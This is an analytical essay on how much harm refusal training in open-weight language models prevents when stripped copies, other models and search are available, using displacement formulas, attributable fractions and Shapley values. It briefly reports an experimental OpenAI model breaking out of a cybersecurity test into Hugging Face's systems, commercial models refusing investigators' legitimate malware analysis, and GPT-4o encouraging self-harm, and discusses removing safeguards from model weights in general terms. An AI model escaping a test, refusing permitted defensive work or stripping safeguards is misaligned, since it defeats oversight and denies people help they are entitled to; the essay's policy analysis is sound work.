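# How much harm refusal training in open-weight AI models prevents when unaligned substitutes exist

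## Open-weight models, refusal training and the substitutes available to misusers

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the trained numbers that turn an input into an output, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all released open-weight language models. Developers usually train these models to refuse requests for help with things like weapons, fraud or sexual abuse material. But a person who meets a refusal can turn to a modified copy of the same model that no longer refuses, a different model or a search engine. How much harm refusals prevent therefore depends on what people do after a refusal, which is much harder to observe than the refusal itself.

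### From pre-training to refusal training

Developers train a model to refuse requests late in its development, after pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training as a process in which developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but has not been trained to follow instructions. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, because it has only been trained to continue text.

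Post-training makes the base model usable for most people. Developers train it further on examples of good responses, then reward outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly and penalise the rest. Instruction tuning teaches the model to do what a user asks, while refusal training teaches it to decline harmful requests and makes up most of what developers call safety tuning. Both can happen in the same phase. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety document for two open-weight models, describes post-training that taught the models to reason, use tools, refuse many kinds of illicit request and withstand prompts designed to bypass those refusals.

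Refusal training does not delete a model's knowledge. Models acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training, and it is hard to remove afterwards (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still know whatever chemistry was in its training data. People can therefore make a safety-removed model, often called "uncensored", which is a modified copy of an open-weight model that no longer refuses but keeps much of the original's knowledge and skill.

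Official releases differ widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small model with its developer's own instruction tuning, complied with about 70% of the requests in a harmful benchmark. Some base models already refuse many harmful requests, so a base model can't be assumed to be an unguarded alternative. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on 200 undisguised harmful requests. The base version of Ministral refused 29.5% of them, LLaMA's 47.5% and Qwen's 97.5%, probably because developers now filter pre-training data for safety or add safety examples to it. Later training raised the refusal rate of all three, but for Qwen it could add at most 2.5 percentage points on this test.

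### What developers give up when they publish weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can do more than train it to refuse. It can also filter inputs and outputs, watch for patterns of abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update had made the model excessively flattering and had led it to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI cannot do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. When OpenAI released that model, it wrote that it would be unable to add further mitigations or revoke access.

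The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that taking down a model's download page can slow its spread. Bengio and colleagues consider removal from hosting platforms a significant barrier to many casual misusers. Motivated people can still find copies elsewhere.

Developers can also ship content filters alongside the weights, but anyone who runs the model can switch them off. The UK AI Security Institute still sees value in such add-ons against accidents and unsophisticated users, and the same applies to refusals. Against skilled, deliberate misusers, the only safeguards left after download are those built into the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, calls safety training the only mitigation that continues to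 apply after release.

Data filtering is another safeguard that comes with the weights. The same framework recommends filtering hazardous material out of the pre-training data, which leaves a gap in the model's knowledge that is harder to undo than a refusal. But filtering seems to work best for whole scientific fields. Casper and colleagues find that it does not durably protect against broad tendencies such as toxicity, and it can hardly remove the ordinary writing skill that a scam email requires. For everyday crime, refusal training is therefore nearly the only safeguard that comes with the model.

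### Where a refused user can turn

A substitute is anything else a misuser could use when a model refuses, including tools that involve no AI. Each requires skill or money, carries risk, or gives worse results, and the size of these drawbacks varies widely.

The closest substitute for a refusal-trained open-weight model is a copy of the same model with its safeguards removed. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and could defeat the safeguards of every one. Most users don't need to do this themselves because, as Tse and colleagues observe, a capable team can strip a model once and publish the result for anyone to download. The main remaining obstacle is hardware, and larger models need more of it. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with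 16 gigabytes of memory, while the larger one needs a single 80-gigabyte data-centre processor. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, describes how demand for the enormous Kimi K3 overwhelmed the computing capacity of its developer, Moonshot AI, within three days. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from the largest open-weight models lies mostly with well-resourced actors, although this would no longer hold if someone with the hardware rented out access to a stripped copy.

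The base version of a model is free where the developer has published it, and it needs no modification. But a base model continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions, so getting useful work out of it takes skill and practice, and the results are less dependable. It may still refuse, as the Qwen figure shows.

Older models stay in circulation even after their developers lose interest in them or regret releasing them. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out after release to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but it still circulates widely. Older models produce lower-quality output, which matters a lot for writing attack software but may matter very little for making a crude fake image.

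Misusers can also turn to other developers' open models. *Red Lines* (2026), a national security assessment of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights. Switching between models of similar size takes little more than a download, although the new model will probably refuse some requests too. OpenAI relied on the availability of other open models when it released gpt-oss. It had trained a private copy of the larger model to be as harmful as possible, and found that on most biology tests one or more existing open models nearly matched that copy without any such training. Other developers now make similar comparisons. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), under a policy published on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek will compare each candidate for open release with the strongest downloadable model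 and the leading closed ones.

People who don't want to run a model themselves can use hosted services without refusals, which spare them the hardware and setup. They may have to pay a fee, and they must trust a stranger who can read and keep every request. Models without guardrails also run on machines that their owners never meant to offer to the public. Vicens (2026), in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, reported that thousands of servers run open models outside the security controls of the big AI platforms. Researchers found hundreds of cases in which someone had removed the guardrails, and warned that criminals could take over such computers.

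Closed models with guardrails offer the best quality, but their lead is shrinking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open models only several months behind. A misuser of a closed model has to hide the purpose of the request or get past the refusals, while using an account that the company can monitor and close. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) notes that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence despite the guardrails.

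Finally, misusers can turn to what people used before chatbots. Web search is free and familiar, but the searcher has to find, judge and assemble the information. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites a trial in which novices with access to several leading AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only a search engine. Search is a poor replacement for AI models in work of that kind, though someone writing a threatening letter hardly needs even search. Ready-made criminal tools such as phishing kits require little skill, but the buyer has to pay for them and deal with sellers who may be swindlers themselves.

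### Two extreme answers

Refusal rates can overstate how much harm a model prevents, because people it refuses may turn to a substitute. A model that declines 95 of 100 harmful test requests has not necessarily stopped 95% of the harm. Published refusal rates are easy to produce and look like a measure of safety, so readers may mistake them for a measure of harm prevented.

The second answer is that refusal training prevents no harm. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave an argument of this type to Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. Stoica argues that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable capabilities from malicious actors elsewhere. He was talking about limits on access to powerful AI, but the reasoning also applies to refusals, since a refusal only redirects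 a misuser who can get the same help from another model. A programmer who writes software for removing refusals made a related point to NPR, describing AI models as information tools like search engines.

Both answers can be wrong. Suppose that a corner shop asks for identification before it sells beer, and another shop ten minutes away never does. One evening the first shop turns away ten customers. Three are adults without identification. Of the seven teenagers, four walk to the other shop, one persuades an older brother to buy the beer, and two give up. The first shop has therefore prevented two underage purchases. Counting refusals would give ten, and assuming that everyone refused buys beer at the other shop would give zero. If the second shop moved in across the street, the number prevented might fall to one or zero, even if the first shop behaved the same way.

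Even the figure of two may overstate the shop's effect, because the teenagers who gave up so easily were perhaps the least likely to come to harm from drinking. If so, the shop prevented a smaller share of the harm than of the purchases. The same is true of AI models, where the quantity that matters is the difference in expected harm between a release with refusal training and the same release without it.

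### Who meets the refusals

How much harm refusal training prevents depends on who the misuser is. Tse and colleagues sort the possible misusers of open-weight models by technical means: ordinary users who modify nothing, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. Zhang separates six attributes, among them money, time and prior knowledge of the harmful subject. The lowest tier for money is under $1,000, and the lowest for time is under 24 hours. Separating the attributes is useful because a misuser can have some and lack others. A small extremist cell, for example, can have little money and poor equipment but still have expertise and months to work.

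AI developers seldom describe potential misusers in detail. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found descriptions ranging from a computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing to just the word "terrorists". Several policies described no one. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published no such descriptions. Misusers' persistence and intent matter at least as much as their technical skill when judging refusals, and it is useful to distinguish four groups.

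Curious or impulsive users ask on a whim, on a dare or in anger. A refusal can stop them, because substitutes only help people who look for them. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. Refusals stop a larger share of attempts in this group than in any other, but many of these users would never have acted on the answer.

Low-skill offenders intend to act but could not modify a model themselves. Their lack of skill protects others less than one might expect, because they can download copies that someone else has already modified. NPR describes a cybercrime forum where one user asked how to get past a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another recommended a program that removes them. These offenders still need to know where to look, have a good enough computer and be willing to make some effort. None of these obstacles is large,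 though each may stop a few people.

Professionals and well-resourced groups can remove refusals themselves. Casper and colleagues hold that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so defenders can at best make removal laborious. Many of these actors also need the model less. Zhang notes that an expert requires only marginal assistance from AI to carry out complex operations. Refusals probably hinder these actors least, even though they can do the most damage per attempt.

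The last group meant no harm. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. Hall reports that Hugging Face's investigators first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code. The investigators then did the work with a Chinese open-weight model. A tally of refusals would count these as harm prevented, although they only delayed people who were responding to an attack.

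## Defining and calculating the harm prevented

The marginal protection of a model's refusal training is the harm avoided because the developer taught the model to refuse before publishing it. People debating open-weight models often confuse this with the marginal risk of a release, which is the harm the release adds to a world that already has other models, search engines and textbooks. A release can have high marginal risk and low marginal protection, or the reverse, so evidence about one is not enough to determine the other.

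### Three versions of the same year

Suppose misusers would do 1,000 units of harm in a given year if the developer never released the model, 1,100 if it released the model without refusal training, and 1,080 if it released the model with refusal training. Releasing the model with refusal training then has a marginal risk of 80 units (1,080 − 1,000), and the training has a marginal protection of 20 (1,100 − 1,080). These add up to 100, the marginal risk of releasing the model without refusal training.

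This sum is normally the most harm that refusal training can prevent. If an unguarded release would add only 5 units of harm, for example, refusal training can't normally prevent more than 5. Testing the finished, refusing model doesn't establish this limit. If that model adds little harm, the reason may be that its refusals work or that it knows nothing dangerous. Refusal training could exceed the limit if the refusing model draws people away from unguarded tools and some of them give up when it refuses. There might then be less harm than if the developer had released nothing.

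OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), examines marginal risk, with extra weight on "differential harm", the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technologies. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most biology tests, existing open models nearly matched even a copy of gpt-oss that OpenAI had deliberately made harmful. Refusals in gpt-oss therefore could not have prevented much biological harm by people able to get help from those models. The comparison does not show how many people were able to do so.

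Tse and colleagues recommend a third measurement, the "safety gap", which is the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards intact and a copy with them removed. They cite evidence that the gap widens as models get larger. But the gap would correspond directly to the harm prevented only if nobody could remove the safeguards and nobody had a substitute model.

### The marginal risk framework

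*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) provides the standard method for assessing marginal risk, which it defines as the extent to which open models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or older technologies such as web search. Its six-step framework is adapted from threat modelling in computer security. Most of the steps also work for refusal training if the question becomes how much harm the training prevents.

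| Step | Question about a release | Question about its refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources? | What would those people do after a refusal? |
| Existing risk | How much of this harm happens without open models? | How much would happen if the same model came out without refusal training? |
| Existing defences | What already limits this harm, such as spam filters or laws? | The same |
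| Evidence of marginal risk | How much harm does the release add? | How much less harm do misusers do when the model refuses? |
| Ease of defending against new risks | Could new or improved defences deal with the added harm? | Would those defences leave anything for refusals to prevent? |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | How will models, costs and attackers change? | How will ways round refusals and rival models change? |

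The step on existing risk changes most. Copies of the model with refusal training stripped out don't exist before its release, so they can't be part of the existing risk when assessing the release. They have to be counted when assessing refusal training, because the release makes them possible. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical baselines, such as offering the same model only through a company's servers, and a release without refusal training can be another.

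Existing defences matter to both questions because they work whichever tool the misuser chose. If an email filter catches nine in ten scam messages, refusing to write them can prevent only a tenth of the harm it could have prevented without the filter.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stressed that these six were insufficient to show added risk from open models, but not necessarily wrong. In their own analysis of two cases, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. The first judgment dates from February 2024, when models were much weaker. In the second case, people had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them, but open image models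 let non-experts target a specific person on an ordinary laptop. They added that users can easily get round the guardrails of open image models. If so, the marginal protection from these guardrails is low, even though the marginal risk from the models is considerable.

The framework is, by its own description, not a complete tool for release decisions, because it does not weigh benefits against risks and covers only known threats. It has also produced few measurements. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear how much counterfactual risk open-weight models pose compared with closed ones. Three months later, Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still did not compare models systematically with existing tools.

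### From blocked attempts to harm prevented

A short formula can express the harm that refusals prevent. N is the number of attempts at some kind of harm that a model's refusals block. An attempt is one person's whole effort towards one goal, so somebody who rephrases a request ten times counts once. Without refusal training, each attempt would succeed with probability p. Each success does harm h, so the expected harm without refusals is N × h × p.

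With refusals, the people behind these attempts can do three things. A share r removes the refusal, perhaps by downloading a copy that someone else has stripped, and then succeeds with probability b. A share s switches to a substitute and succeeds with probability q. Everyone else gives up and does no harm. The expected harm is now N × h × (r×b + s×q), and subtracting it from the earlier figure gives:

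harm prevented = N × h × (p − r×b − s×q)

Dividing by the harm without refusals gives the prevented fraction. N and h cancel out:

prevented fraction = 1 − (r×b + s×q) / p

In the corner shop example, seven teenagers tried to buy beer and five got it some other way, so the prevented fraction was two-sevenths, or 29%. Buying beer always works once someone agrees to sell it, but most attempts at serious harm fail even with help. The two cases below therefore use a low p, and all their numbers are invented.

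| | Casual users | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Success with an unguarded model (p) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Share who remove the refusal (r) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Their chance of success (b) | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Share who switch to a substitute (s) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Their chance of success (q) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Share who give up | 0.3 | 0 |
| Successes per 1,000 attempts without refusals | 100 | 100 |
| Successes per 1,000 attempts with refusals | 47 | 98 |
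| Prevented fraction | 53% | 2% |

The same refusals prevent about half the harm from casual users and almost none from professionals. The part in brackets can be rewritten as (1 − r − s) × p + r × (p − b) + s × (p − q), which separates the effects of giving up, removing the refusal and switching to a substitute. Of the 53 successes prevented among casual users, 30 come from people who give up, 20 from people whose substitute is worse, and 3 from the slight loss of quality or time in removing the refusal. Professionals never give up, and the whole effect among them comes from the few who switch to a slightly worse tool.

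Protection that depends on people giving up can disappear quickly. If word spreads about where to download a stripped copy, and every casual user who used to give up now downloads it, r rises to 0.6 and the prevented fraction falls to 26%, although the model refuses as often as before. The prevented fraction can also become negative. If the professionals who switched found a better tool and succeeded with probability 0.15, refusals would increase the harm by 5%.

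Refusal rates affect the harm prevented through N, which includes only the attempts that the model blocks. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 blocked about 30% on one benchmark. If it blocked the same share of real attempts and all misusers resembled the casual users above, its refusals would prevent 53% of the harm from those blocked attempts, or about 16% of the total. N should also exclude requests the model would have refused without refusal training, which for Qwen would be nearly all of them.

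The formula counts only blocked attempts, so it misses people who never make a request because they expect a refusal. It also assumes that a successful attempt does the same harm whichever tool the misuser uses. A substitute that produces cruder fake images might do less harm, while one that can run unattended might do more. The shares r and s are the hardest to measure because they describe what people do after they leave the model. They depend on how hard it is to get around a refusal, and displacement rates from crime or drug policy are only a rough guide to them.

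### Why a few dangerous users can decide the total

Misusers differ in how much harm they do as well as in how they respond to refusals. Suppose a model blocks 10,000 attempts by casual users, whose successes each do 1 unit of harm, and 100 attempts by professionals, whose successes each do 1,000. If one in ten of each group's attempts would succeed without refusals, casual users would do 1,000 units of harm and professionals 10,000.

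At the prevented fractions above, refusals avert 530 units of harm from casual users and 200 from professionals. They stop 52% of all successful attempts but only 6.6% of the harm. A survey of blocked users would correctly show that refusals work well on nearly all of them, even though most of the harm still occurs.

In epidemiology, Gonçalves and Suzuki (2026) proved a general version of this result in *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions*. When groups that respond differently to a treatment are combined, each group's fraction is weighted by its share of the cases, not its share of the people. In their hypothetical trial, the highest-risk group made up 50% of the participants but had 66% of the weight, while the lowest-risk group made up 20% and had 9%. They advise researchers to report each group separately, along with its weight.

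A group's weight is its share of the harm that would happen without refusals. The professionals in the example have 91% of the weight, so a small error in their prevented fraction greatly changes the estimate of total harm averted. If refusals prevented 5% of their harm instead of 2%, the harm averted would rise by 300 units. The prevented fraction for casual users would have to rise from 53% to 83% to produce the same gain. The professionals' fraction is also harder to estimate, because they are few and secretive.

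### Counting cases that never happened

Epidemiologists have long had to estimate how many deaths a danger causes or a protection averts. The attributable fraction is the share of cases that would disappear if a harmful exposure had been absent. Levin's formula of 1953, described in *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys*, needs only the share of people exposed, e, and the relative risk, RR, which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among the unexposed:

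attributable fraction = e × (RR − 1) / (1 + e × (RR − 1))

If 20% of would-be fraudsters use an unguarded model and it triples their chance of success, there will be 140 frauds for every 100 that would happen without such models. The models therefore account for 40 of those 140 frauds, or 29%.

This calculation fails if the people who seek out unguarded models are more determined to begin with, because a raw comparison would count the effect of their determination as an effect of the model. Correcting the relative risk does not fully solve the problem. *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* explains that Levin's formula still assumes that exposed people, here the users of unguarded models, would otherwise face the same risk as everyone else. If their risk would be higher, the formula gives too low an answer.

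*Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* gives Miettinen's formula, which avoids this by starting from the cases. The formula multiplies the share of cases that involved the exposure by (RR − 1) / RR, where RR is the causal relative risk among exposed people. If half of all successful frauds involved an unguarded model that tripled the offender's chance of success, the models would account for a third of the frauds. This formula suits AI misuse better because investigators can sometimes learn which tools an offender used, while nobody knows how many would-be offenders use each tool.

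Refusal training is a protection, so its effect corresponds to a prevented fraction. Strain, Brage and colleagues (2020), in *Use of the prevented fraction for the population to determine deaths averted*, applied this measure to physical activity in 168 countries. In its simplest form, which ignores confounding, the measure is:

prevented fraction for the population = e × (1 − RR)

Here e is the share of people who have the protection, and RR is below 1. The casual users above have an RR of 0.47, because 47 succeed where 100 would have. If every attempt met a refusal, the prevented fraction would be 53%. If only 30% did, it would be 16%, as in the Mistral example.

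Using a version of the prevented fraction that corrects for confounding, Strain and colleagues estimated that physical activity averts a median of 15% of premature deaths, or about 3.9 million a year. That percentage is a share of the deaths that would occur if nobody were active. They compare it to a shopper who pays £0.80 for an item after a £0.20 discount, which is a saving of 20% on the £1.00 the shopper would otherwise have paid. Similarly, if police record 470 frauds and the prevented fraction is 53%, the 53% is a share of the 1,000 frauds that would have occurred without refusals.

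The result also depends on what is assumed would happen without the intervention. When Strain and colleagues assumed that about 54% of people would be physically active whatever governments did, their median estimate fell from 15% to 4.5%. Refusal training raises the same issue, since some models would refuse many requests without it.

### Whether a refusal would have stopped a particular crime

A court or an accident investigator may want to know whether refusals would have prevented one particular event, such as a fraud committed with an unguarded model. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the probability that an event would not have happened without its supposed cause, given that both did happen.

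The probability of necessity equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, under two assumptions. Exogeneity requires that people with and without the exposure do not differ in other ways that affect the outcome, and monotonicity requires that the exposure never prevents the outcome in anyone. For casual users, success is 0.10 / 0.047 or about 2.1 times as likely with an unguarded model, so the probability of necessity is 53%. For professionals it is 2%. American courts have often treated a relative risk above 2 as showing that an exposure more likely than not caused the outcome, and the relative risk for casual users is just above that threshold.

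Both assumptions are doubtful for AI misuse. Monotonicity fails if some people commit crimes only because a weak model refused them and they switched to a stronger tool. 1 − 1/RR is then only a lower bound, because the crimes that refusals cause offset some of the crimes they prevent. Exogeneity fails if people who look for unguarded models differ from other users, which seems likely.

Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a drug to show how badly trial results can mislead. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients who received the drug died, against 14 of every 1,000 who did not. On these figures, the drug seems responsible for only 12.5% of deaths among its users. But among patients who chose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users died. Combining the two sets of data shows that every user who died would have lived without the drug, because the terminally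 ill patients had all avoided it. A trial that gives unguarded models to random volunteers could similarly produce an estimate that is too high or too low for actual offenders.

Timing adds another difficulty. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, distinguish cases that an exposure caused when they occurred from cases that would not have occurred by the end of the study without it. In their example, 5 of 100 people with a certain gene variant develop liver cancer within 12 years, compared with 3 of 100 otherwise identical people without it. The variant caused three of the five cancers, but one of those three patients would have developed cancer from another cause later in the 12 years, so a comparison at year 12 shows only two extra cases. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls it a common fallacy to read the attributable fraction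 as the probability that the exposure caused a given case.

A refusal may only delay an offender. If someone commits a fraud in September instead of June because a model refused, a count at the end of July shows one fraud prevented and a count at the end of the year shows none. Any figure for harm prevented therefore needs a stated period. A delay can still be valuable, for instance if a software company repairs a weakness before the attacker uses it.

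### When one person's refusal changes another's options

All these calculations assume that treating one person or thing does not change the outcome for another, which statisticians call the assumption of no interference. This is reasonable for a blood pressure pill, because one patient taking it does not raise another patient's blood pressure. Refusal training can violate the assumption, because users refused by one AI model can switch to another.

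Suppose that models A and B each help with 100 frauds a month. A's developer then adds refusals, and 50 frauds a month move from A to B, so A's count falls to 20 and B's rises to 150. The refusals prevent 30 frauds a month, because the total falls from 200 to 170. A researcher who treats B as an unaffected control group would add B's rise of 50 to A's fall of 80 and conclude that refusals prevented 130. This counts the 50 displaced frauds twice, once in A's fall and again in the rise that A would supposedly have seen without refusals.

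Interference also occurs between people, because r and b for an ordinary user depend on whether someone more skilled has published a copy with the refusals removed. An experiment that gives a refusing model to 500 volunteers and keeps them apart would miss this, and would probably overestimate how well refusals work in real life.

Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing whole markets instead of single models or users. They could count fraud across all tools before and after a change, or compare countries with different access, but such comparisons are few and noisy. Tian and Pearl also warn that in economic systems, sudden changes and people's reactions to one another can alter conditions their method assumes are constant. Estimates of r, s and q can therefore become outdated as soon as a new model appears or a copy with its refusal training removed becomes popular.

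### When either of two models is enough

Suppose now that misusers can do 100 units of harm with model A or with model B. The models are equally good, everybody can get both, and nobody can remove their refusals. The harm depends on which of them refuse:

| | B unguarded | B guarded |
|---|---|---|
| **A unguarded** | 100 | 100 |
| **A guarded** | 100 | 0 |

Guarding only A or only B prevents no harm, but guarding both prevents all of it. Philosophers call this overdetermination or redundant causation. Gatto and Campbell quote the philosopher David Lewis's definition: two events are redundant causes of a third if either would have caused it without the other, and it would not have happened if neither had occurred. They warn that redundancy can make a true cause of disease look harmless.

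The displacement formula gives the same answer. While B doesn't refuse, everyone A refuses switches to B and succeeds just as often, so s is 1, q equals p and the harm prevented is zero. Once B refuses too, q falls to zero and A's refusals prevent all of the harm, even though A's developer has changed nothing.

This makes "our refusals would prevent nothing" a weak argument for leaving them out. If ten developers all released unguarded models, each could truthfully make that argument, yet together they would be responsible for the entire harm. The ratchet objection to marginal risk rests on the same reasoning, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that small increases in marginal risk can add up to substantial ones.

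### Sharing the credit between safeguards

If both developers guard their models and the 100 units of harm disappear, one way to divide the credit is last-mover attribution, which credits each safeguard with the difference it makes once all earlier ones are in place. If A's developer acts in March and B's in June, A's safeguard gets no credit and B's gets credit for all 100 units, although both developers did the same thing.

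Epidemiologists face this problem when a disease has several causes. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* cites a study in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together accounted for 51.2%. If researchers remove smoking first in the calculation, they attribute the remaining 10.0% to dust. Removing dust first would generally give a different split. Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, explain that the total is the same in any order, and that averaging over all orders gives each cause a single share. Ten causes can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so in practice researchers average over a random sample of orders.

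Game theorists use the same average to divide the gains from cooperation, and call it the Shapley value. With models A and B there are two orders. Each developer gets 0 when it goes first and 100 when it goes second, which makes an average of 50. The method also handles unequal models. Suppose that B is worse, so that misusers can do only 60 units of harm if B is the only unguarded model:

- If A's developer goes first, it prevents 40 units and B's developer then prevents 60.
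- If B's developer goes first, it prevents nothing and A's developer then prevents 100.

The averages are 70 for A and 30 for B. Together they make 100, as Shapley values always add up to the total.

In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) argues that people should use the Shapley value instead of simple counterfactuals when several parties contribute to a result. In one example, ten people each copy GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it freely. The total damage is 10 million units, and any one of the releases would have been enough to cause it. Judged by counterfactuals, none of the ten did any damage, since the other nine would have released the model anyway. The Shapley value assigns 1 million units to each person.

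Sempere also shows that counterfactual reasoning can lead to bad choices. Suppose twenty people can either join a project that needs all of them and is worth 100 units in total, or each do something worth 10 units alone. Everyone who joins can claim a counterfactual impact of 100, so everyone joins, and the group produces 100 units instead of 200.

Another way to handle such cases is the degree of responsibility, which Chockler and Halpern (2018) illustrate with elections in *Responsibility and Blame*. Each voter on the winning side of a 6–5 election has full responsibility for the result, because changing that one vote would have changed the winner. In an 11–0 win, each voter's degree of responsibility is one-sixth. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) explains that five other votes would have to change before that vote became decisive. Each person in the example of the ten GPT-2 releases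 has a degree of one-tenth, the same as the Shapley value. But degrees of responsibility need not add up to one, and those of the eleven voters add up to almost two. They measure how close someone was to being decisive and are not meant for dividing up a total.

The Shapley value is useful for dividing responsibility or costs after the fact, for example when a group of developers agrees to share the cost of safety training. It stops a developer from gaining credit just by waiting until the others have acted. But each share depends on who counts as a participant. If B's developer publishes nine equally capable models and each counts separately, A's share of the credit falls from a half to a tenth.

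The Shapley value is a poor guide to where to spend additional money. Suppose that checks on DNA orders already stop a certain biological attack completely. Adding refusals that would also have stopped it prevents no further harm, yet the Shapley value would give the refusals half the credit. A developer deciding whether to pay for refusal training needs to know how much harm would occur with and without it.

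That comparison should include what other developers are likely to do. In the case of two equally good models, if A's developer thinks there is a 40% chance that B will also be trained to refuse, training A to refuse prevents an expected 40 units of harm. If training A to refuse would influence B's developer enough to raise that chance to 60%, it prevents an expected 60 units.

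## When raising misusers' costs reduces harm

Anyone who has a model's weights can undo its refusal training, so the training can only increase the money and effort that misuse takes. How much harm this prevents depends on what misusers stand to gain and on the least money and effort they need to get around the refusal.

### The cost threshold

Suppose a misuser expects to gain G from a project and would pay C to carry it out with an unguarded model. Both can include things other than money, such as satisfaction, time or the risk of punishment, as long as the misuser could put a price on them. Without refusals, the misuser goes ahead if G is greater than C. A refusal adds a further cost, A, so the misuser now goes ahead only if:

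G > C + A

The refusal deters people whose expected gain lies between C and C + A. People who expect to gain less than C would not have started anyway, and those who expect to gain more than C + A continue despite the refusal.

A misuser can get round a refusal by obtaining a safety-removed copy, at cost R, or by switching to a substitute, at cost S, which includes any loss of quality. The added cost is the cheaper of the two:

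A = the smaller of R and S

If removing a model's refusal training costs a misuser $500 and a substitute costs $5, the misuser can spend $5 and use the substitute. Making removal ten times as expensive would not raise that cost. Closed models are also substitutes, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cost of defeating their safeguards varied more than a hundredfold, so a misuser blocked by one could look for another with safeguards that cost less to defeat.

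Suppose C is zero and misusers' gains are spread evenly from $0 to $100. An added cost of $20 then deters 20% of misusers, and an added cost of $2 deters 2%. Neither would deter a misuser who expected to gain $10,000.

The people who drop out are also those with the least to gain. If harm is proportional to gain, the 20% who give up at $20 account for only 4% of the harm, and the 2% who give up at $2 account for 0.04%. But harm may not be proportional to gain. Someone who sends a threat on a whim may gain almost nothing and still do serious damage.

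When misuse is already expensive, a refusal deters a larger share of the people who would still attempt it. If the project costs $50 even with a model that doesn't refuse, half the would-be misusers never start, and a refusal that adds $20 deters two-fifths of the rest.

For a single attacker, deterrence can be all or nothing. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who spends money on finding and repairing weaknesses. Once the rate of finding weaknesses multiplied by the rate of repairing them reaches a threshold, the attacker gives up, and more defensive capability does not reduce the modelled loss further. A popular AI model has many misusers with different thresholds, so each extra dollar that misuse costs them deters a few more.

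Many misusers don't weigh costs and gains as carefully as this reasoning assumes. Someone who could make $10,000 may give up after one model refuses because they don't know that another would answer, and an angry teenager may be put off by an obstacle that would cost ten cents to get around.

### Costs paid once and costs paid by every user

One person can remove a model's refusals for everyone else. If the job costs $500 and 1,000 people download the result, the cost is $0.50 per person, which would deter 0.5% of the misusers in the example above. With 100,000 downloads, the cost falls to half a cent per person.

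Even $0.50 per downloader is usually too high, because downloaders tend to pay nothing and the person who removed the refusal training bears the whole $500. The price of removal therefore matters mainly because it affects whether anyone does it at all. Only one person has to think removal is worth $500, and that person may want recognition or object to refusals on principle. A price of $5,000 might deter every volunteer, leaving no copy to share. But if one volunteer pays it anyway, the higher price protects almost nobody.

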